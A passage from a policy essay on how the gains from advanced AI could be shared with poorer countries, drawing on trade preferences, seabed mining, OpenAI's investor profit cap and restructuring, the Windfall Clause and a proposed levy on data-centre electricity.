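| Lower prices in poorer countries | Usually nothing | The company itself |

The forms of sharing that need the least consent also redistribute the least. Permission to buy chips helps only countries that can afford them. Loans help more, but Congress can interrupt new lending, as it did in 2015 when it let the charter of the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, lapse for five months.

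Companies could also block a sharing programme, because they own the models and most of the data centres. They would support a programme that increased their sales and resist one that taxed their profits. American food aid has lasted since 1954 partly because the government bought the food from American farmers and sent much of it on American ships, so farmers and shipping companies defended the programme. Washington could likewise win support in Congress for free compute by buying computing time from American cloud companies and giving it to universities abroad.

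Tying aid to the donor's own suppliers raises its cost by 15 to 30 per cent, on the OECD's usual estimate. At that rate, $100 million of tied compute would buy what $77 million to $87 million could buy on the open market. Tying would also deepen recipients' dependence on the companies concerned. But without industry support there may be no programme at all, just as the ITO never came into being, so that loss seems worth accepting to win over a hostile industry.

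China can approve international agreements quickly. It signed the agreement to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026) ratified it on 6 November, less than four months later. The Havana charter took more than a year just to reach the US Congress. This speed is not strong evidence that China will pay, since the agreement commits members to little expense beyond annual dues. The obstacles in China are probably that its companies need scarce advanced chips for themselves, and that its leaders can cancel a gift as easily as they can approve one, without a public fight.

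### The Generalized System of Preferences

The Generalized System of Preferences (GSP) is an existing form of sharing in which the giver sets the terms. Under it, a rich country charges lower tariffs, or none, on some imports from poorer countries and asks for no tariff cuts in return. Raúl Prebisch, the first head of UNCTAD, campaigned for this in the 1960s, and UNCTAD endorsed it in 1968. The European Community started its scheme in 1971 and the United States in 1976.

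Each importing country writes its own rules for trade preferences. The American law of 1974 left out most clothing and shoes, which many poor countries could make cheaply. A country also lost the preference on a product once it supplied half of American imports of that product or exceeded a dollar limit.

The same law set political conditions. It excluded countries that joined others in withholding vital raw materials, as the oil exporters had, or that nationalised American property without compensation. Both tactics were part of the New International Economic Order, the programme launched the year Congress passed the law, so a government that used them would struggle to get the lower tariffs. In 1984 Congress added conditions on workers' rights and intellectual property.

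Under the General Assembly's 1974 Charter, rich countries "should" grant such preferences. When GATT's members gave them a permanent legal basis in 1979, they used the word "may". Rich countries therefore don't have to offer preferences and can end any they grant. WTO law does place some limits on favouritism. India complained to the WTO when the European Union gave deeper tariff cuts to twelve countries, including Pakistan, for fighting the drug trade. In 2004 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that a donor may treat developing countries differently only if it treats those with similar needs alike. The EU then opened its extra cuts to any vulnerable country that ratified a list of treaties on labour, human rights and the environment.

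A preference cannot be worth more than the tariff it removes, and ordinary tariffs on most goods have fallen a long way since 1971. When the United States removed India from its tariff preference scheme in June 2019 for not opening its markets enough, Indian officials put the loss at about $190 million a year in duties on $5.6 billion of exports, or about 3.4 per cent. India did not give way, and within days it imposed higher duties on 28 American products, which it had been holding back since an earlier dispute over steel.

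*The Perversity of Preferences* (Özden and Reinhardt, 2005) compared developing countries that kept their American trade preferences with countries that lost them, and found that those that lost them went on to adopt more open trade policies. One explanation is that exporters who already have free access abroad have no reason to lobby for lower tariffs at home in exchange for it. Countries may also have lost their preferences because they were already succeeding, so the result doesn't prove that the preferences did harm, but it suggests that a gift can weaken the recipient's reasons for reform.

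The benefit is also unreliable. Congress renewed the American scheme for short periods and repeatedly let it lapse. It expired again at the end of 2020, and four years later Congress had not renewed it. The European scheme has been steadier, though in August 2020 the EU cited human rights in withdrawing preferences on about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to it.

Still, the GSP has operated for half a century, much longer than any agreement that came out of UNCTAD's commodity programme. It probably lasted because it required so little of the countries granting preferences. Their legislatures could protect the industries they cared about and withdraw whenever they liked, so they had few reasons to refuse.

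### The arrangements of 2026

The arrangements now on offer for AI resemble the GSP more than they resemble the ITO or the Common Fund.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | Money | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | Poorer countries that each rich country selects | Tariffs that the rich country gives up | The rich country |
| American AI export programme | 33 groups of companies, and their foreign customers | Customers pay, with conditional federal help | The US government |
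| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding states, and any state that joins | Members' dues, gifts and paid services | A council of members |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and campaigners taking part | No fund yet | Nobody, since it only discusses |

The American programme began with an executive order in July 2025. Companies form groups that offer foreign buyers a full set of AI products, from chips to applications. The Commerce Department runs the programme through its National SI Center, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. By July the department had 78 applications, three times what it expected, and in November it chose 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake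 Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026)).

The chosen groups get priority when they apply for export licences (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Other federal help is conditional (EconoTimes, *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen*, 2026). From 30 November, companies could apply for support on particular foreign deals, according to the Chinese news service Cailianshe (2026).

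Foreign governments have no vote in the AI Exports Program, and hardly anyone would call it benefit-sharing if the customers pay full price. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) criticises it from an American perspective, warning that it may simply approve deals that industry would have made anyway. The paper argues that the government should use the program for economic statecraft. A developing country could agree with the criticism and still worry about the remedy, because Washington would expect something in return for its help. Cheap loans to countries that could not otherwise buy would be real sharing, but administration officials have warned that they lack the staff for their existing commercial diplomacy.

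The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, signed its agreement on 16 July (The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). The number of founding members has since grown to 38, and China was the first of them to ratify the agreement (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)).

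Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examined its rules. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, whereas the Common Fund needed 90. Every state may apply to join, and any member may leave with a year's notice. The council seeks consensus. If that fails, it can decide by two thirds of the members present and voting, provided two thirds of all members attend. China and Togo would each have one vote. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of them could pass a decision.

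WAICO members' dues will follow the scale of the Universal Postal Union, which groups countries into ten classes, plus one for the least developed. The council may also consider a country's ability to pay. WAICO can charge for services and, if the council approves, accept money from governments, companies and individuals. China could therefore finance most of WAICO's work through gifts, and equal votes on the council would give the other members little influence if one member provided nearly all the money.

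WAICO's tasks are to match suppliers with buyers, train people, encourage open-source software and align national rules. Its members do not have to transfer anything to one another. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman promised that it would let all countries share AI's "opportunities and dividends" (Cao and Sun, Xinhua, 2026), but no rule in the agreement guarantees a dividend. Like the ITO, it is open to every state and gives each one a vote, but it requires much less of its members, which is probably why it has come so far so quickly.

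The UN has the widest membership but the least money. In 2024 the Secretary-General's advisers proposed a scientific panel, a dialogue and a Global Fund for AI, and the General Assembly has since created the panel and the dialogue. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia, and should meet again in New York in May 2027. In July 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres said that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, and that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a training network (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)). He has also reported to the Assembly on "innovative voluntary financing options" (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025)). The reliance on voluntary financing matters because voluntary gifts to the Common Fund fell short.

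Developing countries pressed their case at the UN that September. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that they "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of other countries' technology. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 delegations that had raised AI that year, up from 5 four years earlier. Most of the demands Reuters reported were for a voice in making the rules. The campaigners in July had asked more specifically for public investment in computing power and for richer countries to carry heavier duties, as they do in climate agreements. None of them had a way to deal with a government that refuses.

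### Does the rivalry help?

David Fogel, the Commerce Department official who announced the 78 applications, called the contest with China "a race America has to win". Developing countries might hope to gain from that rivalry. Suppose an AI system is worth $500 million a year to a country and costs an American supplier $200 million to provide. A lone supplier can charge nearly $500 million, or charge less and ask for political favours. If a Chinese supplier could do the job for $250 million, the American one can't ask for much more than that, and the country keeps about half the value.

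India's steel industry is a good precedent. In the late 1950s three rival countries, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain, each helped India build a large steel plant. When American support for a fourth, at Bokaro, ran into opposition in Congress in 1963, the Soviet Union took it on. India kept its independence throughout, and neither the West nor the Soviet Union could punish it without pushing it towards the other.

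India could do this because it was large and because each plant could run independently of the others. AI systems from different suppliers are harder to combine. Suppose the country in the example signs an exclusive contract at $250 million, and switching to the other supplier later would cost it the equivalent of $200 million a year. The supplier can then raise its price to almost $450 million before the country leaves. Competition between suppliers helps a buyer most before it chooses one, and the buyer loses most of that benefit when it signs an exclusive contract.

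Washington could also make the choice for it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on selling AI chips to data centres abroad and added five countries to those needing licences (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). By contrast, joining WAICO does not, at least on paper, restrict members' dealings with third parties, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). A government can therefore join WAICO and still buy American chips for now, but it would be relying on American officials not to object.

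Wiaterek and Snoeij add that AI has fewer alternative suppliers than foreign aid. A country that quarrelled with both superpowers could still turn to Sweden for aid, but no Swedish company sells a full set of frontier AI products. So the rivalry probably raises the bargaining power of perhaps a dozen large or well-placed countries while dividing the rest. Countries that sign separate minerals deals with Washington will struggle to hold a common position at the UN. The gains may not outlast the rivalry, just as American support for the coffee agreement faded with the Cold War.

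Developing countries could keep more of the advantage by agreeing on contract terms instead of a common programme. They could refuse exclusive deals, insist on being able to move their data, and publish the prices they pay. Such a pact would need no money or permission from frontier AI states, and each country could still choose its own supplier. It would also avoid the Group of 77's problem of having to satisfy every member's demands in one package.

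### The worry about coercion

Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier AI state could use its control of AI to extract concessions, as countries that control oil or financial networks already do. It could attach conditions to the benefits, such as a ban on developing rival models or a requirement to use only the provider's cloud. It could also withdraw the benefits, as advocates of self-determination fear.

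A supplier's power comes from how much the recipient would lose if the benefit stopped, which can be more than the recipient gained from it. Suppose a health ministry saves $10 million a year by using a free AI system to handle its records, and lets its clerks go. If the supplier then switches the system off, the ministry loses $3 million a month for the year it needs to replace the system. The total loss is $36 million, more than three years of savings. India could easily absorb the end of its GSP tariff preference because American importers simply paid a small duty. A loss like the ministry's would be much harder to absorb, so AI benefits could be much more effective tools of coercion than the GSP was.

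Refusing to share would not remove the danger, though, because countries will buy AI anyway, and suppliers can cut them off without a benefit-sharing scheme. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela. At least five of the seven have since signed the WAICO agreement, including Iran at the end of July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). Some had other reasons to side with China, but countries that cannot buy from one supplier have an obvious interest in another. A sharing agreement would at least let governments set out in writing when a supplier may cut off access.

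Advance notice is the simplest protection. With nine months' warning, the health ministry would lose three months of service instead of twelve, and the cost would fall from $36 million to $9 million. The United States gave three months' notice before ending India's tariff preferences, while the European Union took a year and a half to act on Cambodia's. A fixed notice period would not stop a donor from leaving, but it would make threats to leave less frightening.

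The conditions also need limits. A rule that a hospital may not use donated compute for cyberattacks protects everybody, and most recipients would accept it, whereas a rule that a government must vote with its donor at the UN benefits only the donor. Negotiators could confine conditions to the safe use of AI, list them in advance and let someone other than the donor judge whether a country has broken them. India's case against the European Union shows that a poorer country can win when a rule requires equal treatment and an independent body applies it.

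The objection remains strong for countries with little to trade. They would probably accept conditions that India would reject, because the alternative is less access or none. Paying through a fund in which recipients vote would reduce the pressure on them, but legislators in donor countries who want influence for their money might then approve less of it. A government that cannot get good terms can still choose benefits that would outlast the donor's support, such as trained engineers, a downloaded model or a better power line, over a free subscription that would end with it.

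## Whether promises made before the profits arrive would be kept

The Windfall Clause and most plans for a global dividend depend on a company or a state keeping a promise it made years earlier, when it was poorer and less powerful. When the payment falls due, the intended recipients will have nothing to withhold if the company or state refuses to pay.

The argument for getting that promise early has two premises. Nobody yet knows who will earn the enormous profits, so each contender gives up little by promising a share of them. And a promise in proper legal form will still bind the winner later, when it would no longer choose to make it. If both are true, companies and states should sign now.

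If ten companies had equal chances of winning a $1 trillion prize, promising to share a fifth of it would cost each of them $20 billion on average. Once one company has won, the same promise would cost it $200 billion, and the other nine would have nothing to give. Companies should therefore be more willing to promise before the winner is known. That reasoning fails if the contenders can already guess who will win, or if the winner can get out of the promise or never made it. States have tried early commitments over deep-seabed minerals, and OpenAI has tried them with its own investors.

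### Sharing the seabed before anyone had mined it

Potato-sized rocks called nodules, rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie on the Pacific floor far outside any country's waters. In the 1960s many people expected companies to start collecting them soon, at great profit. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the General Assembly that the few countries with the technology would take everything, and proposed treating the seabed as the "common heritage of mankind". In 1970 President Nixon proposed that miners pay substantial royalties, mainly to help developing countries, and that December the Assembly adopted Pardo's principle by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. Countries did not yet have any mining profits to give up, and hardly anyone opposed sharing them.

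Countries did not turn the principle into rules until 1982. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state could claim any part of the international seabed, and an International Seabed Authority would manage its minerals on everyone's behalf. A company that wanted to mine needed a contract from the Authority and had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would give the company one site and reserve the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own.

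The members promised to finance the Enterprise's first mine by lending half the money without interest, in proportion to their UN dues, and guaranteeing loans for the rest. If the Enterprise could not buy mining technology on the open market, contractors had to sell it theirs on fair commercial terms until ten years after the Enterprise began production.

Countries that mined the same metals on land, such as Zambia and Zaire, wanted protection from the new supply. For an interim period of 25 years, seabed mines together could therefore produce only as much nickel as world demand had grown by in the five years before mining began, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. If demand grew by 30,000 tonnes a year, the ceiling would start at 150,000 tonnes and rise by 18,000 tonnes a year.

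American governments had accepted much of this in outline. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, offered to help finance the Enterprise. But in 1981 the Reagan administration paused the talks for a review, and in July 1982 President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. He objected to the compulsory sale of private technology, to limits that would discourage mining, and to a procedure that would let three quarters of the members later change the system and bind the rest. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

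Metal prices then fell, and nobody started mining. By November 1993 sixty states, nearly all of them developing countries, had ratified the Convention, so it was due to take effect a year later without most of the countries that were supposed to pay for it. Negotiators rewrote the mining rules in a separate agreement in July 1994 to bring those countries in.

| Subject | Convention of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
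|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | Begins with joint ventures, and members owe it nothing |
| Technology | Contractors must sell it to the Enterprise | No compulsory sale |
| Production | A ceiling tied to growth in nickel demand | No ceiling |
| Payments by miners | A fixed schedule, such as 5 per cent of the metal's value, then 12 per cent after ten years | Rates to be settled later, in line with mining on land |
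| Later changes | Three quarters of members could bind the rest | That procedure no longer applies |

The common heritage principle, the Authority, the reserved sites and a general duty to share the benefits all survived. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never voted on it, so the country has never joined even the version that negotiators wrote to suit it.

Congress had made its own promise in a 1980 law that taxed what American companies mined from the deep seabed, to build a fund from which the country could pay its share under a future seabed treaty. The law let the companies mine under a national licence until such a treaty took effect for the United States. The tax was 3.75 per cent of a fifth of the metal's value, so $1 billion of metal would have raised $7.5 million. The tax expired in 1990 without raising anything.

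The licensing part of that law is still in force. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it for seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, and within days the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which handles the applications, let companies apply to explore and to mine in a single procedure. The Authority's secretary-general and the Chinese government had called mining outside the Authority a breach of international law. The United States holds that a state that never joined the Authority may treat such mining as a freedom of the high seas.

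The Metals Company had entered the business through contracts that Nauru and Tonga sponsored, for areas the Authority had reserved for developing countries. In his order, Trump also requested a report on whether it was feasible to share some benefits internationally, as Nixon had proposed 55 years earlier.

The promise to share the gains from seabed mining was easy to make in 1970 because few governments had worked out who would pay. By 1982 the companies that could mine were mostly American, European and Japanese, and their governments knew what they would be giving up. With AI, governments can already see that the largest profits will probably go to companies in the United States and China. Companies are less sure which of them will win, so the argument for signing early is stronger for them than for governments.

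The regime held for thirty years, but states had little to gain by leaving while mining was unprofitable. China, Russia, Japan, France and Germany all explored under the Authority's contracts, and no state mined outside it. The first serious attempt to do so came when Washington decided that it needed the metals for its rivalry with China. Washington now sees AI as part of the same rivalry.

### OpenAI's cap on its investors

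OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, made its promise in March 2019, when it set up a business that could raise money from investors. It limited what those investors and its employees could earn, and anything above the limit would belong to the nonprofit, whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.

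OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor separately. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", apparently for new investments. It also cites 2023 press reports that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times after ten years, and an investor who put in $10 million could receive more than $6 billion.

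By 2025 OpenAI needed far more money than in 2019, and new investors could ask for better terms. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* says that investors in the last two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if the company did not end the nonprofit's control by certain dates. Altman gave a different reason for dropping its cap on investors' returns, saying the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". That reason is weak on its own, because if many companies share the market, few investors will earn 100 times their money, and a cap that nobody reaches costs them nothing. It makes more sense as a point about competition, because an investor comparing OpenAI with its rivals would prefer a company without a cap.

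On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Such a rise would value the company at over $5 trillion if it issued no new shares.

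Whether humanity gained or lost from the exchange depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. The caps were private, so the table below assumes that investors and employees together could have taken at most $1 trillion. It leaves out the warrant, which would add something to the last two rows.

| Total paid to all owners over time | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26 per cent |
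|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse if it earns a windfall, which is the case the cap was meant to cover. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, emphasized timing, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Developing countries were not consulted, though one might reasonably prefer $130 billion soon to trillions that may never come.

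OpenAI does not seem to have broken any contract. In its 2019 announcement, it had warned that it might "update our implementation as the world changes", and it had committed itself to its mission, not to a particular cap. The nonprofit's board could agree to the exchange. The only outsiders with much power over the exchange were the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with them and changed its plans as a result.

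Still, the nonprofit ended up with far more than it would have had without a legal claim. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and held interests worth about $167 billion at the end, including $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The early promise was not kept as written, but it gave the nonprofit something to sell when investors wanted the promise removed.

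Very little of the money has been paid out so far. The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to some 200 organisations in 2025. It has since approved $1 billion of grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost (2026). American law requires private foundations to spend about 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would be over $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it does not count as a private foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that much of its wealth is a stake in the business, not cash for grants.

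The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion, initially for curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks. Medical research could help people everywhere, but no country or person has a right to any of the money. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of critics, asked in The Chronicle whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", because nearly all its directors also sit on OpenAI's board.

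### Could a court make the winner pay?

The Windfall Clause would be harder to revise than OpenAI's cap, because the other party to the contract would be a body independent of the company. O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would enforce it. Those courts favour enforcing promises to charity, even when the charity gives nothing in return, and the body would have a stronger case if it had hired staff in reliance on the money. A shareholder who asked a judge to stop the payment would probably fail, since judges are reluctant to cancel the rights of an innocent third party.

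They also have good answers to the cruder ways of avoiding payment. Moving profits to a subsidiary achieves nothing if the clause counts the whole group's profits. Paying the profits out as dividends first would be illegal, because a company has to allow for its debts before it pays shareholders. Selling the AI systems to a company that had not signed would not help either, because the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the systems were worth.

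That last answer works only once the systems are visibly valuable. If a founder leaves early with the best researchers to start another company, no sale has taken place and the new company has not signed any commitment. OpenAI's profit caps did not apply to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 for reasons unrelated to the caps.

The simplest way for a company to avoid most of its promised payment is to reinvest its profits, which is legal. The imaginary company from the earlier example has a profit of $2.36 trillion, or 2 per cent of world output, and owes $247 billion. If it spends half of that profit on more research, which accounting rules treat as a cost in the year it happens, its reported profit falls to $1.18 trillion and its bill to $10.6 billion. If the research succeeds, the share price rises, and shareholders can sell some shares when they want cash. Amazon reported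 tiny profits for years while its market value climbed into the hundreds of billions. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on market value instead, which is harder to push down without upsetting shareholders, but then a company might owe money in a year when it made no profit.

A government could also stop the payment or take the money first. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract cannot override a tax, and they suggest letting a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax replace the clause, with an independent body to judge which taxes qualify. A purely national tax is a harder case. A legislature facing mass unemployment could raise the company's tax until little profit remained above the clause's thresholds, without breaking any contract. It could also forbid some payments. A trust for every living person would include the people of Iran and North Korea, and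 American sanctions already restrict sending them money.

The company may become too powerful to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a firm earning 1 per cent of world output could outspend its opponents in court or pressure lawmakers and judges. They suggest making the company pay the other side's legal fees, and giving the distributing body a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help it in court. These measures would help if the company still feared losing a lawsuit.

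The remaining gap is companies that never sign. Investors will prefer a rival that keeps all its profits, as OpenAI's investors apparently did. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that companies pay in shares that rank behind those of new investors, so that new investors do not have to share their returns. A company also has less reason to sign once it expects a windfall, so the firms that sign will tend to be the ones least likely to have to pay.

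### A model in which firms want to sign

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models firms racing to build an AI system powerful enough to transform society. In the model, sharing the prize makes the race safer for the firms themselves, which is a reason even strong companies might join a windfall clause.

In the model, each firm has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take, which slows it down. The firm with the highest ability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing. Winning is worth 1 to a firm, disaster is worth 0, and a rival's victory is worth something in between, one half in the main example. The wider the gap in value between winning and losing to a rival, the more care each firm gives up to win.

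A clause pledging the prize to good causes narrows the gap between winning and losing. If every firm pledges the whole prize, the winner and the losers get the same satisfaction from seeing the money given away. No firm gains by rushing, so every firm takes full care.

With two firms and no clause, the paper's formulas give a 23 per cent chance of disaster and an expected result worth 0.58 to each firm. With a full pledge, disaster never happens, and each firm gets whatever value it places on the donated prize. A firm therefore gains by joining if it values the donated prize at least about 0.6 times as much as winning it. With five firms and no clause, the chance of disaster rises to 45 per cent and the expected result falls to 0.33, so a firm would sign even if it valued the donated prize only a third as much as winning it. In general, firms have more reason to join when the race is more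 dangerous.

This depends on assumptions that favour the clause:

- The clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed. That protects each signatory from rivals who stay out, but a single Chinese or American company could then prevent the whole scheme.
- Disaster ruins all firms equally, and no firm can earn a windfall without running some risk of it. A company that thinks its AI is already safe gains nothing from the clause and only loses money.
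- Firms value the donations highly. The owners of an ordinary company would probably value a dollar given to strangers at much less than 60 cents, though they might come closer if they could influence where it went.

Bova and colleagues also ask whether firms would back out once they learnt who was ahead. They find that firms would mostly prefer the existing clause to none, and conclude that an early pledge is credible. But this covers only changes of mind during the race. After the race the disaster has either happened or not, and paying can no longer make it less likely. For each pledged dollar, a winner that values donations at 0.6 gets 0.6 by paying and 1 by refusing. If its rivals expect it to refuse, the pledge does not make the race safer. Bova and colleagues recognise the problem and hope that firms, having so much to gain, will find ways to bind themselves. Their result therefore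 still depends on a court that can make the winner pay.

### Shares, taxes and small levies

A pledge on future profits will probably never cost a company anything. The alternatives cost companies more at the start because they give the public something sooner.

| Remedy | When the public gets something | Easiest way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge on windfall profits | When profits pass a threshold | Reinvest the profits, or never sign |
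| Shares held in trust | On signing | Issue many new shares, or let the trust hoard them |
| Tax on profits or capital | When the law takes effect | Repeal it, or spend the money at home |
| Small levy on electricity | At once | Keep the rate too low to matter |

Shares are the best option when a company reinvests its profits. If the imaginary company spent half its profit on research, the clause would yield almost nothing, while a trust holding its shares would own part of whatever the research produced. The trust would not have to prove in court that a threshold had been crossed. Its stake could still shrink, however. If OpenAI increased the number of its shares by a fifth and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26 per cent to about 22 per cent, although the company would have the money from selling the new shares.

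Getting the shares would be hard. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, buying large stakes on the market would be extremely expensive, managers often block buyers who pass 10 or 15 per cent, and Alphabet's structure makes buying meaningful control impossible. Owning parts of several competing companies might also bring antitrust trouble. Companies could give shares instead, and small non-voting stakes would alarm managers less. But giving away 1 per cent of a company worth $500 billion would cost $5 billion, roughly eight times O'Keefe and colleagues' estimate of their clause's expected cost to a signatory. Companies may still be willing to do it for a government that regulates them. In July 2026 Altman was discussing a 5 per cent stake for a sovereign wealth fund that would belong to Americans, according to press reports relayed by Torres (2026) in *OpenAI Offers US Government a 5% Equity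 Stake*.

Taxes are the hardest of these for a company to refuse, but also the easiest for a state to withdraw. Economists have long had reason to prefer taxing profits to taxing the things a business uses, because a profit tax changes fewer decisions about how to produce. But the American seabed tax of 1980 shows how a legislature's plan to set aside revenue for other countries can fail before any revenue arrives. The law had an expiry date, there were no recipients to defend the revenue, and the legislature did not renew it.

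A small levy that starts at once should avoid the risk of a broken promise, since people who already receive money tend to defend it. Valenti's Intelligence Dividend, a small fee on data-centre electricity, would apply only above about 25 megawatts. The operator would pay it, whoever owned the building or rented the chips. Valenti's example is the Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI rents computing power from Oracle. Companies have joined and left the project since construction began, but the site and its electricity meter have stayed in place. At full size and $2 a megawatt-hour, the fee would come to $18 million to $20 million a year, about 4 per cent of the campus's power bill and a tiny fraction of what the computing sells for.

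Valenti admits that a levy this small is mainly a way of building the institution. The levy might raise $1 billion to $5 billion a year worldwide by 2030. If a fund received $3 billion a year and earned 5 per cent after inflation, it would hold about $99 billion after twenty years, less than the OpenAI Foundation already holds. The rate cannot rise much, because companies could then build their next data centre in a country without the levy.

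The larger sums would come from a second layer, a share of any company's profits above a quarter of one per cent of world output. It would begin as a voluntary commitment, so it would have the Windfall Clause's problems. Valenti wrote in July 2026 that no company was anywhere near that threshold. But at the pace of its latest quarter, NVIDIA's operating income would be $310 billion a year, just below the 2026 threshold of about $316 billion. The company closest to owing money can already be identified, and by Valenti's own reasoning it is getting late to ask it for a promise that would cost it little.

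The levy would start in the United States and pay American citizens. Valenti explains that "the inheritance is humanity's; the meter is in Texas." Other countries could copy it, but a developing country with one large data centre would gain more by asking for computing time. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, five per cent of a 100-megawatt centre's computing time would be worth about $62 million a year if the country could use or resell all of it, compared with $2.6 million from the levy.
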